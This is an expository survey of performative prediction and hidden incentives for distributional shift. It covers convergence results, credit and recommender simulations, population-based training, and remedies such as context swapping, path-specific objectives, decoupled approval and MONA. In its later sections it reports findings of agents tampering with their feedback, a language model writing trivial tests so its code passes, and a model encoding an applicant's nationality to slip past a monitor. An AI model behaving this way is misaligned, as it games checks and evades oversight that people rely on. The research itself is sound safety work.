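With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the model θ = 1 has the lowest possible performative risk, −0.25. (Adding a constant would make the losses positive without changing anything else.) Retraining gives θ = 0.75, which has a loss of −0.281 on the existing data but −0.141 after deployment. Further rounds of retraining raise the loss to −0.079, then −0.044, and eventually to zero. Widening the range of θ can make the gap between the final and lowest possible risk arbitrarily large.

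This is consistent with the distance bound. In the example, L grows with the range of θ, and once ε exceeds γ/2β, the bound is larger than the distance from zero to either end of the range, so it holds without excluding any value of θ in that range.

Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk has a curvature of at least γ − 2εβ under an extra condition called mixture dominance. When one model's parameters lie between those of two others, the condition requires that its data never lead to a higher expected loss than the corresponding mixture of data from the other two. The performative risk is then convex if ε is at most γ/2β, which is half the convergence threshold, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum. For the coins, the formula gives 2 − 4ε, which is exactly the curvature of PR(θ).

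Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but stable models can still perform poorly. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the model forecasts θx for a person with a positive feature x, and the outcome is θx multiplied by a random number that averages 1. Every forecast is right on average, whatever θ is, so every model is stable and retraining never changes the starting model. But the outcomes spread out in proportion to the forecast, so the performative risk grows with θ², and the only optimal model is θ = 0. A real case might partly resemble this example. Miller and colleagues mention a student who hears a prediction of a poor exam result, stops studying, and gets that result.

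### Searching for the optimum

Changing θ affects the performative risk by changing both the loss on the existing data and the data itself. Retraining accounts for only the first effect, whereas Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's division of the problem into learning and steering covers both. To account for the second, the bank needs to know something about D.

One way to lower performative risk is to deploy slightly altered versions of the current model and see which do better. This requires no theory of how people react, but it is slow. In the convex case, getting within Δ of the lowest performative risk takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples for a model with d parameters.

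Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs fewer samples when each data point is a baseline value plus a shift proportional to θ. The bank first deploys a series of random models and estimates the size of the shift by regression. It then deploys the model θ = 0 to collect baseline data, and computes the best model offline from the baseline and the estimated shift. This takes on the order of d/Δ samples when the data and the model have similar numbers of dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with ten parameters and Δ = 0.01 would need a thousand samples instead of a million.

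The saving depends on the assumption about the shift. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that when no map in the chosen family matches reality, the resulting error adds to the ordinary statistical error. Collecting the data is also awkward outside a simulation, because a bank, for example, would have to use random models to decide real loan applications. Perhaps this is why retraining remains attractive even to people who know that it is a way to find a stable model rather than an optimal one.

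### The credit simulation

The simulated bank from the previous section is the standard test of these results. Its 18,357 records came from a public credit-scoring competition, and 45 percent of the people in them had defaulted. Applicants could manipulate three features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. The bank predicted default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex.

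Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large, consistent with the theorem. In a version with only two features, both open to manipulation, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and successive models oscillated when ε was large.

The threshold was very conservative. The penalty gave γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so γ/β was at most 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues tried only one value of ε low enough for the theorem to apply, 0.01. They also tested a version of retraining that takes one gradient descent step in each round instead of finding the best model. None of their values of ε met the convergence condition they had proved for this version, but it still converged for the small ones.

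Miller and colleagues used the same simulator to compare methods for finding the optimum with methods for finding a stable model by updating on one observation at a time. With ε = 100, far outside the range of any guarantee, their two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than it was on a nearly static population. The stability-seeking methods barely improved after 10,000 samples, and the method based on altered models never reached useful accuracy despite extensive tuning.

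They also found that the optimum-seeking methods did clearly better at ε = 0.0001, and took this as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones even when people hardly react. This seems doubtful because, by the argument behind the distance bound, the performative risks of a stable and an optimal model differ by at most Lε times the distance between them, which should be tiny here. More likely, the stability-seeking methods had not yet reached the stable model. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples at this setting, while the method based on altered models had not fully converged after a million.

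All these experiments used data on real people but simulated their reactions with a formula, so they test the mathematics and not how loan applicants behave. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that only a small part of the literature contains real-world experiments. A bank that deploys one model can observe reactions only to that model, and those reactions may take years.

### Neural networks

The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Many settings of a network's parameters give identical predictions, so there is no single best setting for retraining to approach.

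Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by treating the data as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This also drops the unrealistic assumption that people react to the exact parameters. The loss has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, and squared error meets this condition for any kind of model.

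They redefine sensitivity to match. For two models with prediction functions f and g, they require

χ²(D(f), D(g)) ≤ ε‖f − g‖²,

where ‖f − g‖² is the average squared difference between the predictions over the original population. The χ² divergence measures how much the two distributions differ in the probability they give to each kind of example, relative to how common that kind is. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and let C be a limit on how many times rarer any kind of person can become after deployment. Retraining then converges to a unique set of stable predictions if

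√(Cε) · M/γ < 1,

provided that the average of any two of the available prediction functions is also available. A network of fixed size generally lacks this property. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. The left side of the condition must be below ½, and retraining only reaches a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The better the network can approximate the right predictions, the smaller this neighbourhood is.

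The new measure of sensitivity is stricter about the data because it uses the χ² divergence. This divergence is infinite if one model leads to examples that would never occur under another, so the theorem excludes such shifts. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which retraining oscillates between two models however small ε is, which shows that the theorem would not hold with the Wasserstein distance instead.

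They tested the theory on the same credit data with a small network and a different kind of reaction. The bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk of default and δ is a constant. A rejected applicant replaces the features open to manipulation with those of a randomly chosen person. The theory guarantees that retraining the network converges when δ is above about 0.67, and it did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. However, predictions in this setup range only from 0 to 1 − δ, so the guarantee applies only if the bank rejects at least two thirds of every kind of applicant and the model can change an individual's chance of rejection by no more than a third.

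Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee by Li and Wai for smooth losses that need not be convex. Training reaches a model for which the slope of the risk on the data it induces is close to zero. Small adjustments to that model bring little improvement, but a very different model might do better even on the same data.

### Forecasts that match outcomes

All these theorems assume that similar models produce similar data. Decisions made at a cut-off break this assumption. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some fixed value, a student's real chance may jump when the prediction crosses that value.

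The randomized forecasts that Perdomo proposed in answer to Morgenstern can be stable even in such cases, provided that forecasts affect outcomes but not features. A forecast p for a person with features x must satisfy

E[c(x, p)(y − p)] ≈ 0

for every function c in a chosen collection. The term y − p is the forecast's error, and c picks out a group of cases. For example, c might equal 1 for students from one school with a forecast near 30 percent, and 0 for everyone else. The forecaster passes if the errors roughly cancel out within every such group. This property is known as multicalibration. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster who passes a suitable collection of these tests is also performatively stable, in the sense that no model in a given comparison class does better on the resulting data. No limit on the sensitivity of the data is necessary, and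 the forecaster can reach this point from about as much data as a similar guarantee would take in a world that did not react.

This resolves the example that cycled between 1 and 0. If the forecaster tosses a coin between ½ and a forecast just below it, as in the earlier election example, the loss is about ¼. No forecast could have had a lower loss, so stability does not increase the loss in this case.

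A forecaster can also pass statistical tests while incurring a much higher loss than necessary. In the example behind Perdomo's negative result, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50 percent, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomizes between 50 percent and very slightly more passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. The event happens half the time, and the loss is about 0.25. The forecasts match how often the event happens but explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always forecasting 0 would have made the event happen 1 percent of the time, and always forecasting 1 would have made it happen 99 percent of the time. The loss in either case would have been 0.01.

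Both of these forecasts are performatively optimal. If the event is default on a loan, one forecast leads to almost no defaults and the other leads almost every borrower to default, yet both have the same squared error. Perdomo points out that the loss could reward particular outcomes instead of accuracy. A bank that counted a loss of 1 for every default would choose the forecast of 0, but it would do so even if that forecast were badly wrong, as long as the forecast kept defaults low.

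## Hidden and revealed incentives to cause shift

In performative prediction, a model that lowers its performative risk by making its data easier to predict has done what its designer asked. Krueger and colleagues think the same behaviour may be a fault, because a performance measure defines the goal without defining which ways of reaching it are allowed.

A designer could try to add a reward or penalty to the performance measure for every strategy and side effect. Krueger and colleagues think this is intractable for real systems. Learning the measure from people's feedback helps only partly, since a system can also score well by changing people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. Their alternative is to choose a learning algorithm that will not find the unwanted strategy. Two algorithms with the same performance measure can behave differently, so choosing the algorithm is part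 of specifying the task.

With this approach, the designer doesn't have to foresee every form of manipulation. If a recommender's training ignores later readers, it gains nothing from any manipulation whose benefits come later. The approach also allows readers' tastes to shift when they come across a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues would not want a recommender that tried to prevent that.

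### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise, it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour more often than chance. An engineer may know about an incentive that is hidden from the learner.

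A test set, the data that researchers keep out of training to measure a finished model, is an everyday example of a hidden incentive. Memorising the test answers would raise the score, so the incentive exists, but researchers hide it by withholding the answers. They partly reveal it if they repeatedly adjust the model in response to its test score, even though the scoring formula hasn't changed.

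At the news site, there is an incentive to drive readers away if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. Training that treats each click separately hides this incentive. Comparing several recommenders after a month and keeping the most accurate could reveal it. Even then, the surviving recommender might not drive readers away, perhaps because predicting who will leave is too hard, or because making better predictions is an easier way to raise accuracy.

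Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop version of their paper, that meta-learning (using one learning process to tune another) can "create a hidden incentive". In the later terminology, the incentive already exists and meta-learning reveals it.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Related research examines which incentives are present in the first place. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, its utility (what it maximises) and other variables. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if choosing how to influence X, independently of the decision's other effects, would change its expected utility.

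Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. In their recommender example, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the agent may have an incentive to control those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the agent has no such incentive on them because it cannot change them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had introduced a broader notion, the intervention incentive, which was not limited to what the agent can influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) argued that this notion overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

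One possible repair is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than real clicks. The diagram then has no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the utility. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest doing this with a model of how many clicks each post would get if offered alone.

The method needs no numbers, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. A path also shows only that some system with this structure has the incentive, not that every such system does. Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with the difference between having an incentive and acting on it. Someone drawing the diagram has to decide which utility the agent maximises, and for a learning algorithm this may not be obvious from the code. Krueger and colleagues designed two very simple environments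 to find out by experiment. A learner in a complex environment might ignore a revealed incentive because it lacked capacity or data, but if a learner doesn't pursue the incentive in an environment this simple, the incentive is probably hidden.

### Sacrificing one prediction to improve another

The supervised learning test has no inputs. At each step the learner outputs predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ of two random targets, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. The target y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The target y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a state that the learner cannot observe. In state 1 the variance is σ², and in state 0 it is zero, so y₁ is exactly 0. The next state is 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

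Both targets average 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest loss at any single step. But raising ŷ₂ to just above 0.5 removes the noise in y₁ at the next step. This adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² later, so the incentive is present whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. The learner passes if it keeps predicting values near 0 and fails to the extent that it predicts ŷ₂ above 0.5.

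A learner that adjusts its predictions by gradient descent on the current loss should pass, because that gradient depends only on the current error. It moves ŷ₂ towards 0 at every step, regardless of the state that follows.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

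| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. An agent earns −½ per step if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero, so the agent is meant to be myopic and should defect. Unusually for a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the failure, because the agent accepts a lower reward now to improve its future circumstances.

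The aim is to make the agent short-sighted because a shift in the data can only raise later rewards, so a truly myopic learner has no incentive to cause one. The test shows whether setting the discount factor to zero is enough to produce such a learner. Krueger and colleagues also varied how much immediate reward the agent lost by cooperating, including versions where it lost none or gained some. These versions served as baselines for distinguishing a real bias towards the future from chance or poor optimisation.

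### What population-based training changed

With plain training, almost all learners passed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plain algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T training steps, an outer loop ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Because PBT copies the learners' parameters as well as these settings, it can directly select for behaviour that changes the data, and can do so many times in one run.

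The performance measure stayed the same, with PBT ranking learners by their loss or reward on the last step of each interval. Even so, large populations often failed both tests. Shorter intervals made failure more common because the outer loop ran more often. Krueger and colleagues expected larger populations to fail more often too, since they are more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well by improving its own future. The experiments confirmed this for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

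"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" gives an example of how selection can sustain cooperation even when T = 1. Five agents, A₁ to A₅, all cooperate and earn 0. A₁ then switches to defecting and earns ½, so PBT copies it over A₂. On the next step, both defect. A₂ earns ½ because the last move in its environment was to cooperate, while A₁ earns −½ because the last move in its environment was to defect. PBT then copies A₂ over A₁.

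Krueger and colleagues stop there and remark that the cycle repeats. If we continue with the same rules, both defectors earn −½ on the third step, while the other three agents still earn 0. PBT therefore copies a cooperator over one of the defectors. The new cooperator first earns −1 because of the defection it inherited, so PBT overwrites it with another cooperator. This changes nothing, and a step later it earns 0. PBT replaces the last defector in the same way. Defection spreads to two agents and then dies out, although PBT never used more than one step's reward.

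### A longer horizon or a correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the failures under PBT. One is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the learner does. The other is that the outer loop exploits a correlation between an agent's present policy and its circumstances. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperators tend to get good rewards, even though cooperating lowers the reward on each step.

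A control experiment isolated the effect of the longer horizon by replacing PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, which shows that a longer horizon in the outer loop can reveal the incentive without PBT. This is weaker evidence about PBT itself, which never summed the rewards over an interval and failed more often when intervals were short. The correlation seems to explain that pattern better than the longer horizon does.

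To isolate the correlation, they trained agents without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again zero, and the agent chose at random 10 percent of the time. If the previous move were equally often cooperation and defection, the estimates would be the column averages in the table, 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the previous moves are the agent's own, so during a run of defections most defections earn −½, and during a run of cooperation most cooperative moves earn 0.

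In 10 of 30 runs, the agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and the estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. Given the payoffs in the table, these averages imply that about 7 percent of cooperative moves and about 57 percent of defections followed a defection. In a long run, an agent must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so these figures imply that it cooperates about 86 percent of the time. That agrees with the 80 to 90 percent in the plotted runs.

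The estimates stay level because gains in the estimate for defecting don't last. An exploratory defection during a stretch of cooperation earns ½ and raises that estimate. Once it is higher than the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −½ each time, which lowers the estimate again, and the agent soon returns to cooperating. In the other 20 runs, the agents settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

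To produce these failures, Krueger and colleagues set the initial state to cooperation and gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −½. Without an initialisation of this kind, every agent learned to defect. They did not prove that the cooperation lasts, although it persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result is best read as a counterexample, showing that an algorithm can settle on behaviour that increases future rewards even when a discount factor of zero removes those rewards from the formula.

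Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They trained two versions of a Q-learning algorithm on the same feedback, but only one version corrected for how often it updated each action. The two converged to different behaviour. They concluded that knowing an algorithm's feedback function is not enough to determine what it optimises.

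### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues next looked for the same effect in their simulated news site, which has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty g(x) and a level of interest W(x, y) in each article type y. At every step the simulation draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender puts one article type, ŷ, in the top position. The reader then clicks on an article according to their interests. Two updates follow:

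g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 · W(x, ŷ)

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + 0.003

The simulation then rescales the reader type's interests to a fixed overall length, so when interest in one topic grows, interest in the others shrinks. The change in loyalty produces covariate shift, and the change in interests produces concept shift.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 such learners, each in its own copy of the site, with and without PBT. Here PBT only replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate, once every ten steps. They repeated this in 20 trials, using the same random seeds for both conditions.

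With PBT, accuracy rose faster and further. The mix of readers and the readers' interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Some shift occurs in the simulation whatever the recommender does, so the comparison tests whether PBT adds to it.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift simply because they keep showing readers what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared PBT with plain training at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with less shift than plain training below 60 percent accuracy and more shift above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals.

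This comparison is harder to interpret than the two tests. When PBT copies a learner into another site, the readers there have a different history. The learner might reach a given accuracy only once that site has become very uniform, which would produce the same pattern without any selection for causing drift. The 60 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the printed formulas, under which no article type can attract more than about a quarter of a reader type's clicks. The experiment must have used either a sharper rule for choosing articles or a different measure of accuracy. The results held only when the initial mix of readers was nearly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

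### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner sacrifices present reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Under PBT, which ranks learners against each other, the sacrifice counts against the learner because it helps a competitor. If N is larger than the interval T between rounds of selection, a round takes place before any learner returns to an environment it has altered.

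In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain training and eliminated the failures of Q-learning. The exception was a population of ten agents with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this. One possible explanation is that PBT quickly fills a small population with copies of the same agent. A cooperator would then usually inherit its environment from another cooperator, restoring the correlation that swapping was meant to break.

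Context swapping failed in the recommender. The copies of the site started with the same readers but drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one could be wrong in another. Without population-based training (PBT), swapping mainly slowed learning, and with PBT it had no clear effect on the speed or amount of shift.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the recommender experiment with 100 random seeds and some changes, such as ten recommendations per step. At first, context swapping seemed to work, because it slowed learning and readers' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, apparently because training in varied environments kept them from overfitting to any one, and interests ended up drifting more than without swapping. Farquhar et al. also point out that each learner eventually returns to every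 environment, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

The method is difficult to apply outside a simulation because it needs many similar environments that do not influence each other. A real news site has one readership, whose members talk to each other. If the site divided its readers into twenty groups and rotated the recommenders among them, each recommender would get readers whom the others had already changed.

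### Scoring an action as if tastes had not moved

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing the incentive by changing what training optimises. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The designer scores each action by its effects along causal paths that avoid the delicate part. In practice, the designer computes the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

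They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and a shortcut is worth 10, but a person is standing in the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the shortcut. If training scores every action as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the shortcut. It responds to changes in the delicate part without having any incentive to cause them.

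For the recommender, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated interests as delicate and loyalty as legitimate to influence, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that PBT used for selection. One version calculated accuracy as if readers still had their original interests. Another used the interests readers would have developed under random recommendations, and a third used a simple rule for how interests tend to develop. All three reduced the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others.

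Drift did not stop, however, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed readers' interests. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. In an example from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, the content that most interests a user also happens to be radicalising, so a recommender would radicalise the user even with no incentive to do so. Their method also requires a causal model good enough to simulate what would have happened otherwise, because experiments alone generally cannot identify these effects over several steps.

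### Approval in place of outcomes

Uesato and colleagues replace observed outcomes with a person's judgement of each action. They worked on tampering, in which an agent interferes with the feedback that trains it. Their example is a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. In their method, decoupled approval, a supervisor rates how good an action would be in the long run, and the agent maximises this rating with no weight on later ones. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

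The separation matters because an action can corrupt the rating that follows it. Suppose that pressing a button adds a fixed amount c to the next rating. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, pressing the button looks good. If it asks about an independently chosen action, c is added equally, on average, to the rating of every action it might ask about. Because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, this equal bonus cancels out of the expected update. The proof covers only additive corruption and assumes that the supervisor can judge long-run effects correctly.

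Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples and the rating is stored as the distance between two blocks that an agent can push. They compared two common training methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, and counted an episode as tampering when the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
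|---|---|---|
| Standard, on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sighted approval accounted for most of the improvement, but was not enough by itself. Agents trained that way did not seek out the blocks, but did move blocks they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients brought it down to the rate of an agent whose feedback was secure. These results average only two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. A human rating a news recommender would find it much harder to tell how a single article will affect a reader over a year.

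In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied short-sighted optimisation to language models. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to maximise the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Planning ahead must therefore come from the overseer's foresight rather than from observed results. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

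In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which made the code easy to write. This resembles the incentive to cause shift, since the model used one step to make the next one easier. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests. In another experiment, ordinary training led a model to pass on a loan applicant's nationality in a code that got past a monitor meant to catch such references, but training with MONA did not.

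Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because it also prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It doesn't prevent flattery or other faults that earn a high reward in a single step. They also found that when the approval depended on actual outcomes, agents could learn to game the reward over several steps despite the short-sighted optimisation. The PBT results suggest that the protection could also be lost if a developer trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the best results in use, because that selection would act as an outer loop with a longer horizon.

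The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training a language model to predict the next word is not myopic. Later predictions draw on internal calculations made at earlier positions in the text, so training also shapes those earlier calculations to help predict later words. This is a weaker kind of foresight than the two tests are designed to detect, because the training text is fixed and the model cannot change it to make the next word easier to predict.

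When a language model is in use, its outputs change its later inputs. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that this feedback can lead a model to optimise an objective while it is running, with harmful side effects. Because this optimisation happens after training, a training algorithm that hides the incentive would not necessarily prevent it.

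## The incentive tests restated as performative prediction

Both of Krueger and colleagues' tests can be written in the notation of performative prediction, because each learner's behaviour determines the distribution it faces on the next step. In that notation, a learner passes by reaching the performatively stable point and fails by moving towards the performative optimum. This derivation uses both groups' published definitions but does not appear in their papers.

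### Learning and steering

Suppose model φ is in use and an engineer considers replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on the existing data, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). If the bracket is negative, the new model shifts the data to a distribution that is easier to predict.

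This is close to Krueger and colleagues' observation that a recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by changing its users. At the imaginary news site, error fell from 22.5 to 16.7 percent when 25 mixed readers left. The whole drop came from steering, since the program predicted no individual reader any better.

ADS covers any shift that the system causes, while the bracket measures only the shift's effect on the loss. For example, a forecast that moves drivers between two equally predictable roads causes ADS but produces no steering gain. The bracket is positive when a model makes its own data harder to predict.

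The size of each part depends on the order of the changes. The formula changes the model first and the data second. For the biased coins, going from the stable model to the optimal one in this order raises the loss by 0.0069 and then lowers it by 0.0111. Changing the data first lowers the loss by 0.0083, and changing the model then raises it by 0.0042. The total is the same in either order, but the amount due to steering has no unique value. In the two incentive tests, the order makes no difference.

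### The first test

A model in the supervised test is a pair of predictions, θ = (ŷ₁, ŷ₂), and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. (Averaging the errors instead would halve every figure below.) After one step in place, a model alone determines its data. The target y₂ always has variance 1, while y₁ has variance σ² if ŷ₂ is at most 0.5 and variance zero otherwise. The risk of a model φ on the data from θ is therefore

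Risk(φ, D(θ)) = φ₁² + φ₂² + 1 + σ² · [θ₂ ≤ 0.5],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Only the first two terms depend on φ, so (0, 0) is the best model for every distribution that can arise. It is the only stable point, and its risk is σ² + 1. Predicting 0 and just above 0.5 gives a risk of about 1.25, which is lower whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. No model is then optimal, because the risk approaches 1.25 as the second prediction approaches 0.5 from above, but predicting exactly 0.5 does not trigger the change.

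With σ² = 1, and with 0.5⁺ for a number just above 0.5, the losses are:

| | Model (0, 0) | Model (0, 0.5⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from (0, 0) | 2 | 2.25 |
| Data from (0, 0.5⁺) | 1 | 1.25 |

The left-hand model does better in each row, which makes it stable, but the right-hand model does better on the diagonal, where each model faces its own data. Switching from the left-hand model to the right-hand one raises the loss from 2 to 2.25 through learning, and steering then lowers it by 1.

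The convergence theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 doesn't apply here, because the distribution map jumps. When ŷ₂ crosses 0.5, the distribution of y₁ moves by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.8σ, however small the change in ŷ₂. Retraining still reaches the stable point in one step from any start, because the jump changes only the variance of y₁, and the best prediction under squared error depends only on the mean. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of endless cycling, the jump changes the mean, so the best prediction changes too.

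### The second test

In the prisoner's dilemma test, let q be the probability that the agent cooperates now and p the probability that it cooperated last time. The four rewards in the table combine into one formula for the expected reward:

p − q/2 − ½.

The policy q is the model, the previous move is the data, and the loss is the negative of the reward. Because the formula averages over the present move, the loss depends on which policy one evaluates, whereas the reward of a finished run does not.

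If p is fixed, the reward is highest at q = 0, so always defecting is the best reply to any past and the only stable policy. It earns −½ per step. A policy that stays in place produces its own past, so p = q and the reward becomes (q − 1)/2. This rises linearly from −½ for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation, so constant cooperation is optimal. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating first loses ½, as its reward falls to −1, and then gains 1 from steering.

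The 2020 theorem doesn't cover this test either, this time because the loss is linear in q and so not strongly convex. The distribution map is smooth, with a sensitivity of 1. As before, retraining converges in one step, because the past adds the same amount to the reward of both actions.

Both tests therefore have the same structure: the learner can give up c now to gain b on the next step, with c = 0.25 and b = σ² in the first test, and c = ½ and b = 1 in the second. The incentive is present when b exceeds c. Krueger and colleagues' variants of the second test change c. If c is negative, cooperation is both stable and optimal, so cooperating is not evidence of foresight. If c is zero, every policy is stable, but only constant cooperation is optimal. If c is above 1, defection is both stable and optimal. An agent's choice to cooperate or defect therefore cleanly distinguishes the stable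 policy from the optimal one only when c is between 0 and 1.

### Following one slope or two

The gradient of the performative risk has two parts:

∇PR = ∇₁ + ∇₂.

The first part is the average slope of the loss on the current data. The second is the change in loss from moving the data while the model's predictions stay fixed.

Repeated gradient descent, which Perdomo and colleagues studied alongside full retraining, follows only ∇₁. The plain learners in both tests are noisy versions of it. This is less obvious for REINFORCE in the second test, because each reward depends partly on the previous move. But the agent cannot see that move, so the move adds the same expected amount to the reward for either action, and these amounts cancel in the average update. That leaves only the immediate reward lost by cooperating, which pushes the agent towards defection.

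Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, add the missing part. Their performative gradient descent assumes that the engineer knows the general form of the data distribution, such as a normal curve, but not how its parameters depend on the model. The method has four steps:

1. Make the first few updates by repeated gradient descent, and estimate the distribution's parameters after each deployment.
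2. Compare these estimates across recent deployments to find how fast the parameters change with θ.
3. Use this rate to estimate ∇₂, and add it to ∇₁.
4. Update the model, deploy it, and repeat from the comparison.

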